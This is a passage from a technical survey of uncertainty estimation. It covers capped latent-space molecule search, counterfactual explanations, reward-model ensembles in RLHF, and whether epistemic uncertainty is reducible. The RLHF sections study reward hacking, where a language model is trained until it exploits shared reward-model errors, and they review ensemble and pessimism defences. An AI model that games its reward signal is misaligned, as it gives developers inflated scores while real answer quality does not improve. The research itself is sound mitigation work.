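On input B from the lesion example, step 3 gives 0.495, the exact mutual information, whichever class is drawn. For molecules, the estimates varied 2 to 10 times less between runs than estimates from strings drawn uniformly at random. A simpler method, which adds up the uncertainty of each character as if the characters were independent, was nearly as good on short arithmetic expressions but did poorly on molecules.

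The search rejected points whose mutual information was above a high percentile of the values on the training data, such as the 99th. If every point in a batch of 20 was above this threshold, the search took the one with the lowest mutual information. The objective was a standard score that is higher for molecules that dissolve in oil rather than water, and lower for those that are hard to make or contain large rings. The table compares searches over increasingly wide regions of the latent space.

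| Search bounds | Valid molecules, no cap | Valid molecules, cap | Best score, no cap | Best score, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 33% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 11% | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 1% | 5% | 10.3 | 27.6 |

The cap improved both the scores and the number of valid molecules at every search width. Even with the cap, though, wider searches found higher scores but produced fewer valid molecules.

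A second experiment used a decoder that can only produce valid molecules. Notin and colleagues checked the results with filters that the search had not used, which reject molecules likely to be unstable, reactive or laborious to make. Without a cap, the ten best molecules had an average score of 17.0, but only 1% of them passed. With the cap, the average was 6.0, and 89% passed. Among molecules that passed, the ten best averaged 5.3 with the cap and 0.3 without it. The cap thus reduced the nominal score by about two thirds, but nearly all of the lost score came from molecules that a chemist would probably have rejected. Limiting the search to points that are likely under the VAE's prior was too restrictive. Most molecules passed (82%), but the best of them averaged only 2.0.

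### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a version of an input altered so that a classifier puts it in a different class. For someone whose loan application was rejected, it might be the same application with $10,000 more collateral. The explanation is useful only if the change is small and the altered case is realistic. Finding one is an optimisation problem, and the smallest change that works is often an adversarial example, a change that exploits an error in the classifier but has no meaning to a person.

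Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, looked for altered inputs that an ensemble was certain about. They reasoned that low epistemic uncertainty indicates that an input is realistic, meaning similar to the training data, and that low aleatoric uncertainty indicates that it is unambiguous. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts the feature with the most influence on the members' loss for the desired class. It stops when the average prediction gives that class a high enough probability. If the probability reaches 1, total uncertainty is 0, so both kinds of uncertainty are 0. The method therefore sets a threshold on average confidence and does not measure disagreement separately, so an altered input like C would pass.

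Schut and colleagues measured realism using networks that were each trained to reconstruct examples of a single class. Their score is the reconstruction error of the desired class's network divided by that of the original class's network, so lower is better. Their algorithm scored 0.98 on handwritten digits and 0.89 on measurements of breast tumours, compared with 1.11 and 1.06 for the adversarial attack they had adapted it from. However, its changes to the input were 2.7 times as large as the attack's on digits and 2.1 times as large on tumours. Realism stopped improving once the ensemble had about ten members.

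In *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) applied the entropic average to the members' losses and kept the result below a limit. They trained 20 networks on slightly different subsets of the data, found a small change to the input that produced the desired prediction from one network, and then adjusted the altered input until it met the limit. On a set of German credit records, the initial changes produced the desired prediction from 59% of the networks on average and had a size of 1.13 (the sum of the changes to all features). A moderate limit raised these figures to 77% and 1.71, and the strictest raised them to 100% and 3.46, about three times the initial size.

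These averages leave out the applicants for whom the search couldn't meet the limit. Noorani and colleagues also measured acceptance with the same 20 networks that the search used, so the results don't show whether another network would accept the altered application.

In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) explicitly limited mutual information. On nine tabular datasets, this produced more plausible inputs than maximising the probability of the desired class alone. But a full method based only on uncertainty did poorly on similarity to the original, number of features changed and even plausibility. Adding a penalty for distance from the original greatly improved similarity and plausibility. Sokol and colleagues also point out that linear classifiers become more certain as an input moves away from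 the boundary between classes, even where there are no data. A search that only minimises the uncertainty of such models could therefore move indefinitely far from any real case.

### Ensembles of reward models

To train a language model on human preferences, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model on their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. If this raises the predicted reward without improving the answers, researchers call it reward hacking.

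In an early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which pairs of summaries people should compare, and found no significant improvement. On synthetic data with a known amount of noise, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, instead used disagreement to restrain training. They compared combining the models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and found that the last two reduced reward hacking. They explain that the mean isn't cautious because one model that greatly overrates an answer can raise it, as happens with Y. Taking the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model, which can differ from answer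 to answer, doesn't overrate the answer. All the models overrate Z, so even its lowest score is too high.

Answers like Z do occur. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the reward models made similar errors on some kinds of answer. Ensembles worked better when their members had different random seeds from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This fits the later finding that language models branching from one run lose much of their disagreement.

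Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used disagreement to penalise the language model more for changing the probability of answers whose rewards are uncertain, while leaving the rewards themselves unchanged. In a simulated choice among three options, where the worst option had the noisiest score, ordinary optimisation was worse than random choice 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the new method. But the simulation gave each option an independent error with a mean of zero and a known variance, so it contained nothing like Z. The accompanying theorem also requires the new method to move no further from the starting point than the ordinary one, so some of its safety may come from changing less.

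### A common formula for caution

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived most of these rules from the entropic average. They imagine an adversary who reweights the reward models to minimise an answer's mean reward plus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the original weights. The adversary does best by giving each model m a weight proportional to e^(−r_m/β). On Y with β = 1, the model with a reward of 3 receives 95% of the weight. The reweighted mean is 3.16 and the penalty is 0.89, which add up to the 4.05 in the table.

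If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the entropic average is exactly

μ − s² / (2β)

This is the variance rule from Coste and colleagues, with a specific value for the multiplier. It uses the variance rather than the standard deviation, and doubling every score quadruples the variance, so a multiplier that works on one scale of rewards won't work on another. The formula can also be far too cautious when the distribution isn't Gaussian. On Y with β = 0.5 it gives 0, which is below every model's score, while the entropic average is 3.55. With only five models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

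Hahami and colleagues suggest taking β from the penalty that already keeps the language model close to its starting version, though they acknowledge that the two settings do different jobs. They don't test this choice. Their framework also has an optimistic version, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. With β = 1, this version gives Y a score of 7.95. The mathematics therefore doesn't show that caution is correct. The case for caution depends on expecting the search to exploit the reward models' errors.

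### How correlated errors limit an ensemble

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* examines how much protection an ensemble gives when its members' errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in this work, consider J judges (reward models or language models that grade answers) whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. If no judge is systematically more generous than another on a given prompt, then

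variance of the mean's error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. Its expected value and the variance of the mean's error add up to σ², the variance of each judge's error. As the correlation ρ between the judges' errors rises, disagreement therefore falls and the mean becomes less reliable. With four judges and σ² = 1, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected disagreement from 0.375 to 0.075 and increases the variance of the mean's error from 0.625 to 0.925. Adding judges cannot reduce that variance below ρσ². In one test with real models, averaging four judges was only as effective as averaging about 1.5 independent ones.

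Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the judges' scores alone. The three scores of 8 for Z are consistent with both a true quality of 8 with no error and a true quality of 2 with an error of 6 in every score.

They then bound the damage when a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and v is the variance of the mean's error, the winning score overstates the answer's quality on average by at most

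√(2v ln K)

apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt, which can't affect the choice. With v = 0.625, the bound is 2.08 for 32 answers and 2.94 for 1,000. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation of 0.5 would only lower the second figure to 2.63. The bound grows slowly with K, but this is reassuring only if the search doesn't lead to answers with larger errors. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that keeps adapting to the judges during training, unless the errors stay within the same limits.

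Afrin and Shihab compared several rules for choosing among answers to 120 mathematics problems with checkable solutions. A small language model, which was right only about 3% of the time, wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing by the judges' mean score found a correct answer for 12 problems, while choosing by the lowest score or with a penalty for uncertainty each found one for 13. A difference of one problem is too small to show whether caution helps. The evidence that several judges are better than one is stronger, since five judges found correct answers for 2.8 percentage points more problems than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

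### A cautious starting point

Some developers hope to prevent reward hacking by keeping the language model close to familiar behaviour before optimising it against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this made later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on recorded preferences at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly training held the model to its original behaviour. They then optimised each version against the mean score of three smaller reward models. As conservatism increased, their measure of cumulative damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and then 145.8, and the reward models' average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

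This is weak evidence, because three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The measure adds up the periods when the predicted reward, relative to its starting value, exceeded the true accuracy, relative to its own. For most of the training, the opposite was true. In the least conservative run, the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests that the formula divided by a starting accuracy of 0. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the effect to less varied output from the more conservative models, but output entropy was almost the same in all three models (0.81 to 0.82).

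The study also doesn't test a limit on disagreement, because the later optimisation used the plain mean. At most, it gives a reason not to rely on a conservative start instead of a limit during the search.

### The cost in useful novelty

A disagreement limit can stop a search from exploiting an error that only some of the models make. But it treats good and bad candidates alike when the models disagree about them. If Y's true score is 9, as one model predicted, and X's is 5, every cautious rule in the table loses 4 points by choosing X. The loss is likely to be greatest in work such as drug design, where the aim is to find something unlike the known examples.

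How strictly to limit disagreement depends on what happens to the winning candidate. A laboratory that will test each molecule before anyone takes it can include some on which the models disagree, since the main risk is a wasted test. A developer who trains a language model on millions of scored answers can't check each one, so they have more reason to set a strict limit.

Another option is to penalise unfamiliarity directly with a density check. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, used GPT-4 to identify answers that had exploited the reward model. They found that these answers were outliers in the reward model's internal features compared with answers from before the optimisation, and they penalise an answer's distance from those earlier answers. This could catch Z if the flaw makes it look unusual, but it could also penalise an answer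 that is unusual because it is better. Miao and colleagues note that a constraint has to be loose enough to let the language model explore but strict enough to stop reward hacking.

### Checking the result with a separate evaluator

The way to find out whether a limit works is to score the winners with an evaluator that the search did not use, such as human raters, a laboratory measurement or an exact check of the answer. The designer should choose this evaluator in advance and keep it out of the training of the reward models and the choice of the limit. The check then has four steps:

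1. Run the search at several strengths, for example choosing the best of 4, 32 and 256 answers.
2. Score the winners, and some randomly chosen answers, with the separate evaluator.
3. Look for the point at which the search's own score keeps rising but the separate score levels off or falls.
4. Repeat with and without the disagreement limit, to see whether the limit delays that point and how much quality it costs before then.

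The sample must include winners on which the models agree closely, just as it must when accepted predictions are checked. If human raters give Z a 2, the models' shared flaw is obvious.

Using another learned model as the evaluator is convenient but risky, because it may have the same flaw. Banerjee and colleagues used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the truth in their ensemble experiment, so their results depend on that model being right where the ensemble is wrong. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

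Random error in the evaluator can also look exactly like an error the judges share. If the evaluator rates an answer 1 point too low, every judge appears to have overrated that answer by an extra point. Afrin and Shihab show that using two evaluators with independent errors can correct for this. The designer computes the judges' apparent errors against each evaluator, then takes the covariance between the two sets. The evaluators' own errors cancel on average in this covariance. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, their formal bound was too wide to rule anything out, and they estimate that a precise bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

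The evaluator also stops being independent once its results influence the search. If a designer tries twenty limits and keeps the one with the best score from the evaluator, that choice partly reflects the evaluator's errors. The designer then needs fresh ratings or measurements to check the final choice.

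## Whether reducible uncertainty is the right target

New ratings and measurements cost money, so a designer wants to know in advance how much uncertainty they would remove. Mutual information is usually taken to measure this reducible uncertainty, and on that reading a user should trust a prediction when little of it remains.

Jain and Bates describe mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the model's parameters. Someone who could look up the right parameters would get that reduction on average. Collecting data achieves it only if the data reveal which parameters are right, which depends on where the data come from.

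### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Young built an example in which no amount of training data reduces the mutual information. Inputs come from two regions. All the training examples lie in the first, where each label is a fair coin toss. The task is to predict a label in the second, where every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect on the training labels.

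The same is true of two coins, one fair and the other with either two heads or two tails. A person who tosses only the fair coin learns nothing about the trick coin, so after a million tosses they still give the trick coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads. As in the earlier example of such a coin, its mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and its expected member entropy is 0. A single toss of the trick coin reduces the mutual information to 0.

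Two standard statements about epistemic uncertainty contradict each other in the case of the trick coin. If epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information, all the uncertainty about the coin is epistemic. If it is the part that more training data would remove, all the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, even though one toss would remove it.

The coin needn't be so extreme. Suppose it lands on one side 90% of the time, but nobody knows which side. The mutual information is then 0.368 nats, the same as in the earlier example of the two kinds of clinic. Tossing this coin once lowers it to 0.146 on average, and five tosses lower it to 0.013. Tossing the fair coin leaves it at 0.368 forever. (An ensemble might not report the 0.368 at all, as Young's collapse theorem shows.)

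Training data rarely leave out a region completely, but a small share of relevant examples may not help much. If one toss in 1,000 is of the biased coin, the uncertainty eventually disappears, but an average of 0.21 nats remains after 1,000 tosses. Young proves that the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to the share of relevant examples.

Reducibility therefore belongs to an uncertainty and a data source together. Reducible uncertainty is the part that further data from a stated source would be expected to remove. Young uses this to replace the usual two categories with three:

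| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing, even if the right model is known | Half of the lesions that look like A are malignant |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the training source | The clinic has few photographs of a common type of mole |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data obtained in another way | The clinic sees only adults, and the patient is a child |

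The sample-reducible part of epistemic uncertainty is the current mutual information minus the lowest average value it could reach with unlimited data from the training source. The mechanism-reducible part is how much further it could fall if the user also had access to a stated set of other sources. Some uncertainty may remain even then, and it fits none of Young's three categories. For example, knowing which side the biased coin favours would remove the uncertainty, but nobody could find out if no source could reveal it.

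### Apparent noise that can be removed

The standard measures can also make the opposite error, labelling reducible uncertainty as noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, trained a deep ensemble to predict a quantity from one input. The true curve oscillated rapidly on the left of the input range, where the data had almost no noise, and was smooth on the right, where the data were noisy.

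On the left, regularisation made all the networks smooth over the oscillations in much the same way. The ensemble reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty there, the reverse of the truth. The cause is that each network learns its noise variance from the gap between its predictions and the observed outcomes:

learned variance ≈ true noise variance + (error of the predicted mean)²

If the true noise variance is 0.01 and every member's mean is wrong by 0.3, each member learns a variance of about 0.10. An engineer who mistook this variance for noise would see no reason to collect more data or loosen the regularisation, though either might remove most of it. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues saw the same effect in classification, where expected member entropy fell steeply as the training set grew.

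Other apparent noise goes away only with a richer model, as when a second feature separated two overlapping classes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from the kind that is irreducible because the underlying theory is itself random. The standard formulas treat both the same way, so a user can't tell from a high expected member entropy which kind they have.

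### What one observation is worth

Young also derived an exact formula for how much an observation reduces the mutual information. Let J be the hidden variable, Y the label to predict and Z the new observation, and write I(J; Z) for the information that Z gives about J, given the data already collected. One can count the information that Y and Z together give about J in either order:

I(J; Y) + I(J; Z | Y) = I(J; Z) + I(J; Y | Z)

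Here I(J; Z | Y) is what Z would still reveal about J if Y were already known. Rearranging gives

I(J; Y) − I(J; Y | Z) = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

The left side is how much observing Z reduces the mutual information, on average. The right side is the information Z gives about J, minus the part that has no bearing on Y. Young calls the subtracted term redundancy, which is confusing because it is the information that Y would not have supplied.

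Suppose nobody knows whether a rare type of mole is usually malignant, or whether a common type is, and the answer for one type tells us nothing about the other. The next patient has a mole of the common type. A biopsy of a rare mole may reveal as much about J, which covers both questions, as a biopsy of a common one. But everything the rare mole's biopsy reveals would still be new if we already knew the patient's diagnosis, so it doesn't help predict that diagnosis. The BALD score includes only I(J; Z), so it rates the two biopsies equally.

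An observation's reduction in epistemic uncertainty can even be negative. Let J and Y be two independent tosses of a fair coin, and let Z record whether they match. Before Z is observed, knowing J doesn't help predict Y, so the mutual information between them is 0. Afterwards, anyone who knew J could work out Y, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats. The total uncertainty about Y is 0.693 nats both before and after. The observation has moved that uncertainty from aleatoric to epistemic without making the prediction worse.

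Young found a milder version of this in an experiment with an unknown curve. All the training data came from inputs between −3 and 3, and a hidden variable determined how strongly the curve varied outside that range. For a label at input 4, the mutual information rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 observations to 0.0145 with 32. Young concludes that such data "never helps and strictly hurts".

That is too strong as a statement about predictions. Under exact Bayesian updating, a learner cannot expect an observation to raise total uncertainty on average. The rise also depends on treating only the hidden variable as unknown and the rest of the curve as noise. If J includes everything that connects the data to the label, as a network's full set of parameters normally does, the expected member entropy stays the same on average, so mutual information cannot rise on average either.

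Individual results can still raise the mutual information. In the lesion example, one malignant biopsy lowers the mutual information for another lesion like B from 0.495 to 0.115, because nearly all the weight moves to two of the members. If the next biopsy finds a benign lesion, the two results offset each other and the mutual information returns to 0.495.

### Defining reducibility by the expected result

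*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers a definition that doesn't involve a hidden variable. It starts from the measure h introduced earlier, which is the loss a user expects from the best available action. If p_n is the prediction after n examples and p_{n+m} the prediction after m more, then

expected uncertainty reduction = h(p_n) − E[h(p_{n+m})]

The expectation is over the examples that the source would actually supply. As m grows without limit, this quantity becomes the reducible uncertainty, and the rest of h(p_n) is irreducible.

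Calculating the reduction requires a loss, a learning method and a source of data, and changing any of them can change the result. For the trick coin, with logarithmic loss, the reduction is 0 if the data come from the fair coin and 0.693 if they come from one toss of the trick coin. If the user instead names the side the trick coin will land on and loses 1 for a wrong answer, the reduction from that one toss is 0.5. The learning method can be anything that turns data into a prediction, so the definition also works for a single network.

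The reduction may be negative when new data are most useful. Suppose that 1% of lesions like C are malignant, and that retraining with new labels moves the average predicted probability of malignancy from 0.99 to 0.5. Total uncertainty rises from 0.056 to 0.693 nats, but the prediction's distance from the true distribution falls from 4.5 to 0.64 nats. The uncertainty reduction is −0.637 nats, even though the prediction is much better. Expected uncertainty reduction measures how the learner's uncertainty is expected to change, so it can't replace a test of whether predictions improve.

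Nobody can observe the effect of unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction in uncertainty from a limited amount. The current model usually has to simulate the new labels, because the real ones aren't available yet, and an update that takes less compute often has to replace retraining. Both approximations are likely to get worse as the number of new labels, m, grows.

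### BALD as an estimate

The BALD score is one such estimate. It uses labels simulated by the current model, assumes exact Bayesian updating and looks one label ahead. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions, it can serve as an estimate of two quantities. One is how much the prediction's entropy would fall with unlimited data, which is what people usually mean by reducible uncertainty. The other is how much information the next real label will provide about the parameters.

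A coin example shows how far BALD can be from the long-run reduction in predictive entropy. Suppose a person starts with a uniform belief about the bias of a coin that is in fact fair, and the first toss lands heads. They now give heads a probability of 2/3, and the BALD score for the next toss is 0.137 nats. With unlimited tosses they would learn that the coin is fair, and the entropy of their prediction would rise from 0.637 to 0.693 nats. The long-run reduction is therefore −0.057 nats, which BALD overestimates by 0.193. The next toss of the fair coin will provide 0.085 nats of information about the bias on average, which BALD overestimates by only 0.051.

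The error comes from simulating the next toss with a probability of 2/3 when the true probability is 1/2. It shrinks as data accumulate. After ten tosses with five heads, BALD overestimates the long-run reduction by 0.040.

Bickford Smith and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for a fair coin and for a Gaussian quantity with unknown mean and variance, using 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and 50 repetitions. They chose cases where inference is exact and the model family contains the truth, so only a lack of data could cause errors. BALD was a better estimate of short-run information about the parameters than of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, which it estimated only coarsely. There is no reason to expect smaller errors with a large neural network, where inference is approximate and the model family is probably wrong.

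They then asked why BALD is useful for choosing which examples to label. If it worked by estimating the long-run reduction in uncertainty, then using a better estimate of that reduction should lead to better choices. In the active-learning experiments they examined, the entropy of the average prediction tended to be the better estimate, but choosing by BALD led to better predictions. They suggest this is because active learning optimizes over only the next few labels, where short-run information about the parameters matters more.

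The explanation fits the results, though they don't claim that it holds in general. BALD's advantage isn't universal either, as the tabular results of Hofman and colleagues showed. In the experiments in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), a different measure worked best for active learning. Bickford Smith and colleagues also note that scores aimed at the predictions a user cares about can do better than BALD, as the rare mole example would suggest.

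### Doubt about parameters and doubt about predictions

BALD measures information about a network's parameters, but a user can remain unsure of them without being unsure of any prediction. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, worked out how this happens in networks with one hidden layer.

The simplest case is swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections. This moves the weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. No data can distinguish the two arrangements, so a faithful posterior covers both.

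A network with more units than it needs also has a continuous range of equivalent settings. Suppose one unit multiplies its input by 2, replaces negative results with 0 and multiplies what remains by 3. For a positive input x, it outputs 6x. Two units can split this output in any proportion. If one produces a quarter of it, its weights are √0.25 × 2 = 1 and √0.25 × 3 = 1.5, and it outputs 1.5x. The other has weights of about 1.73 and 2.60 and outputs 4.5x. The total is still 6x, and the squared weights sum to 13 with either one unit or two, so a Gaussian prior centred on 0 gives both arrangements the same probability density.

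Rügamer tested the theory on simulated data from a network with five hidden units, using up to 16,384 training examples. When the fitted network also had five units, the variance of its predictions shrank towards 0 as the data increased, but the variance of its weights stayed constant. Within a single arrangement of the units, the variance of the weights vanished too, so the remaining weight variance came from swapping units.

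This kind of doubt is irreducible, but it gives no reason to distrust a prediction. Mutual information correctly excludes it, because each label has the same probability under all the equivalent settings. The doubt does matter to engineers who work with the weights themselves. In a further experiment on continual learning, where a network must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, it distorted the estimates of which weights were important and made later updates too restrictive.

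The trick coin is the opposite case, because the learner can know everything about the process that generates the training data and still be unable to predict the label. "Epistemic uncertainty remains" could describe either case, so anyone who writes it should specify what is uncertain.

### Replies to the counterexample

One reply to Young is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, and a toss of the trick coin is data. Young accepts that most practitioners would say this if asked. But on that reading, a high score doesn't show which data to collect. Young also points out that many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the same source, which treats "reducible" as reducible by more data from that source. Researchers make the same assumption when they validate an estimator by showing that its estimates fall as the training set grows.

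The reply is stronger for BALD as Houlsby and colleagues used it, because they computed the score for each input they could choose to label. For the two coins, the score is 0 for tossing the fair coin and 0.693 for tossing the trick coin, so BALD correctly selects the trick coin. Young's example is a problem for systems that respond to a high score on one input by labeling other inputs, or that can't obtain a label for the scored input.

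Another defence is that the usual reading is correct under certain conditions. Bickford Smith and colleagues agree that the source of the data stops mattering in the long run if the model is correctly specified, updating is exactly Bayesian and the source supplies dense samples from the whole input space. They call these conditions very strict, and any departure from them makes the source matter again. A straight line fitted to x² violates the first condition, the ensemble that smoothed over the oscillations violates the second, and Young's example violates the third. The conditions resemble those behind the bootstrap equivalence theorem, and real networks fall short of them in similar ways.

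### Dropping or refining the distinction

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that dividing uncertainty into reducible and irreducible kinds doesn't suit systems that hold conversations. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on the country, and no amount of training data will reveal which country the user means, so the uncertainty is irreducible for the question as worded. But the system can remove it by asking the user. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries contain ambiguities of this sort.

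Kirchhof and colleagues draw on older engineering work by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that modellers choose whether to call an uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic, and use the label to signal which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues propose that researchers start with the task, such as withholding an answer or asking a question, and use whichever score works best for it. They concede that the distinction is still useful in training, particularly for choosing what to label.

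Jiménez and colleagues would keep the distinction but divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources. Three are the causes that Huang and colleagues separated: the limits of the model family, data variability and procedural variability. The other two are systematic distortion from training, such as from regularisation, and a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. This division is more practical than a single epistemic score because each source calls for a different remedy. More data from the same place reduces data variability but does not fix a model family that is too simple.

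Jiménez and colleagues tested how much of this an ensemble captures by training networks on 20 fresh datasets from the same simulated source, with ten random starts for each. Jain and Bates's experiments lacked this direct comparison. The networks trained on fresh datasets disagreed more than those in an ordinary deep ensemble, whose disagreement reflected only the random starts. Bootstrap ensembles also underestimated this spread.

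Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. This is a sensible warning against assuming that a low score means there is little left to learn, but the estimates aren't strict lower bounds because they can exceed the reducible uncertainty. After one toss of the fair coin, BALD was positive although the long-run reduction in uncertainty was negative. For the trick coin, mutual information is 0.693 although more of the same data wouldn't reduce uncertainty at all.

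The two camps differ less in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Both want users to define each term and state what they will use the estimate for. Users can do most of this by naming the source of data, and an experiment can then test whether an uncertainty is reducible.

### Checking reducibility by retraining

The most direct experiment is to add data and see what happens. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, did this on a large scale by training models on growing subsets of the same dataset and measuring their average uncertainty on a fixed test set. In most of their experiments, mutual information fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples N:

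mutual information ≈ c × N^γ, with γ below 0

If such a curve holds, an engineer can fit it to small subsets and predict the benefit of buying more data. Rosso and colleagues tried this on a simple two-class problem with 100 to a million training points. A curve fitted to training sets of up to a few thousand points accurately predicted the mutual information for much larger ones.

How quickly epistemic uncertainty fell with more data depended on the architecture and the training settings, and sometimes it didn't fall at all. In a language model fine-tuned through a Bayesian adapter, it stayed flat whatever the amount of data, which the researchers attribute to the vast amount of text used in pretraining. It rose with more data when they combined Monte Carlo dropout with a training method that seeks out flat regions of the loss. Users therefore have to measure how uncertainty changes with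 data for their own model.

Rosso and colleagues varied only the amount of data. To test reducibility as defined here, a user also has to vary the source:

1. Choose the inputs that matter, such as photographs of children's lesions, and set aside labelled examples of them.
2. Write down the predicted reduction on these inputs. On the usual reading, a large supply of data should remove all of the mutual information, and a fitted curve gives a prediction for a smaller batch.
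3. Obtain a small batch from each candidate source, for example more patients from the same clinic, patients from a children's hospital, and a second measurement for existing patients.
4. Retrain with each batch, using several random seeds. Retrain without any new data as well, to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. Compare the predicted reduction with the observed change in total uncertainty, and also record the change in the loss on the labelled examples.

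A user who can't afford pilot batches can rehearse this with existing data, by leaving out one clinic's patients and then adding them back.

If the mutual information is high and only data from the children's hospital reduces it, the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, and more patients from the original clinic would be a waste of money. Measuring the loss can reveal what the uncertainty scores miss. If uncertainty falls while the loss stays the same, the models have become more confident without becoming more accurate. The loss can also fall while uncertainty rises, and correcting the error on C with new labels would have this effect. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give another reason to measure the loss. They argue that earlier scaling laws for uncertainty describe only the part that disagreement reveals.

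A flat result is hard to interpret because the batch may be too small to show a slow decline. Young designed a formal test for this problem. If data from a source carry no information about the hidden variable, the mutual information can't fall on average, so a significant fall proves that the source is informative. But the absence of a fall doesn't prove that the source is useless. In simulations with 8,000 datasets of each size, the test detected an informative source in all ten runs and gave no false alarms in ten runs with an uninformative one. The test needs the exact mutual information, which is available only when the user knows the true set of possibilities and their probabilities.

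### Collecting data, trusting predictions and limiting a search

Reducible uncertainty is the right target for collecting data as long as the user specifies the source and the predictions that matter. BALD is reasonable for ranking candidate inputs when the user can label those inputs themselves and plans only a few labels ahead. It poorly predicts how much uncertainty will eventually disappear, so the decision to spend a large budget should depend on a retraining experiment. BALD is also 0 on inputs like C, so some of the budget should go to random examples.

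Reducible uncertainty is mostly the wrong target for deciding when to trust a prediction. A person who must bet on the trick coin now has a 50% chance of losing, exactly as with the fair coin. One toss would remove the uncertainty about the trick coin, but that only helps if they can make the toss before betting. Reducibility matters when the user can investigate first, as with input B. Otherwise the decision depends on the expected loss, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* finds, in both theory and experiment, that it is best to reject predictions by total uncertainty, using a measure that matches the loss. In the same paper, mutual information did well at a different task, detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

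A limit on a search should depend on how wrong the predicted score might be for the candidates the search selects. Whether data could reduce that error later doesn't matter for this purpose, because the search will exploit the error now. Irreducible disagreement is therefore no reason to relax the limit. Reducibility matters when the designer wants to loosen the limit safely. More ratings of ordinary answers may improve predictions for the unusual answers a search finds as little as tosses of the fair coin improve predictions for the trick coin. The designer should collect ratings of answers that the search produced, then retrain the reward models and check whether their errors on new answers of that kind have shrunk.
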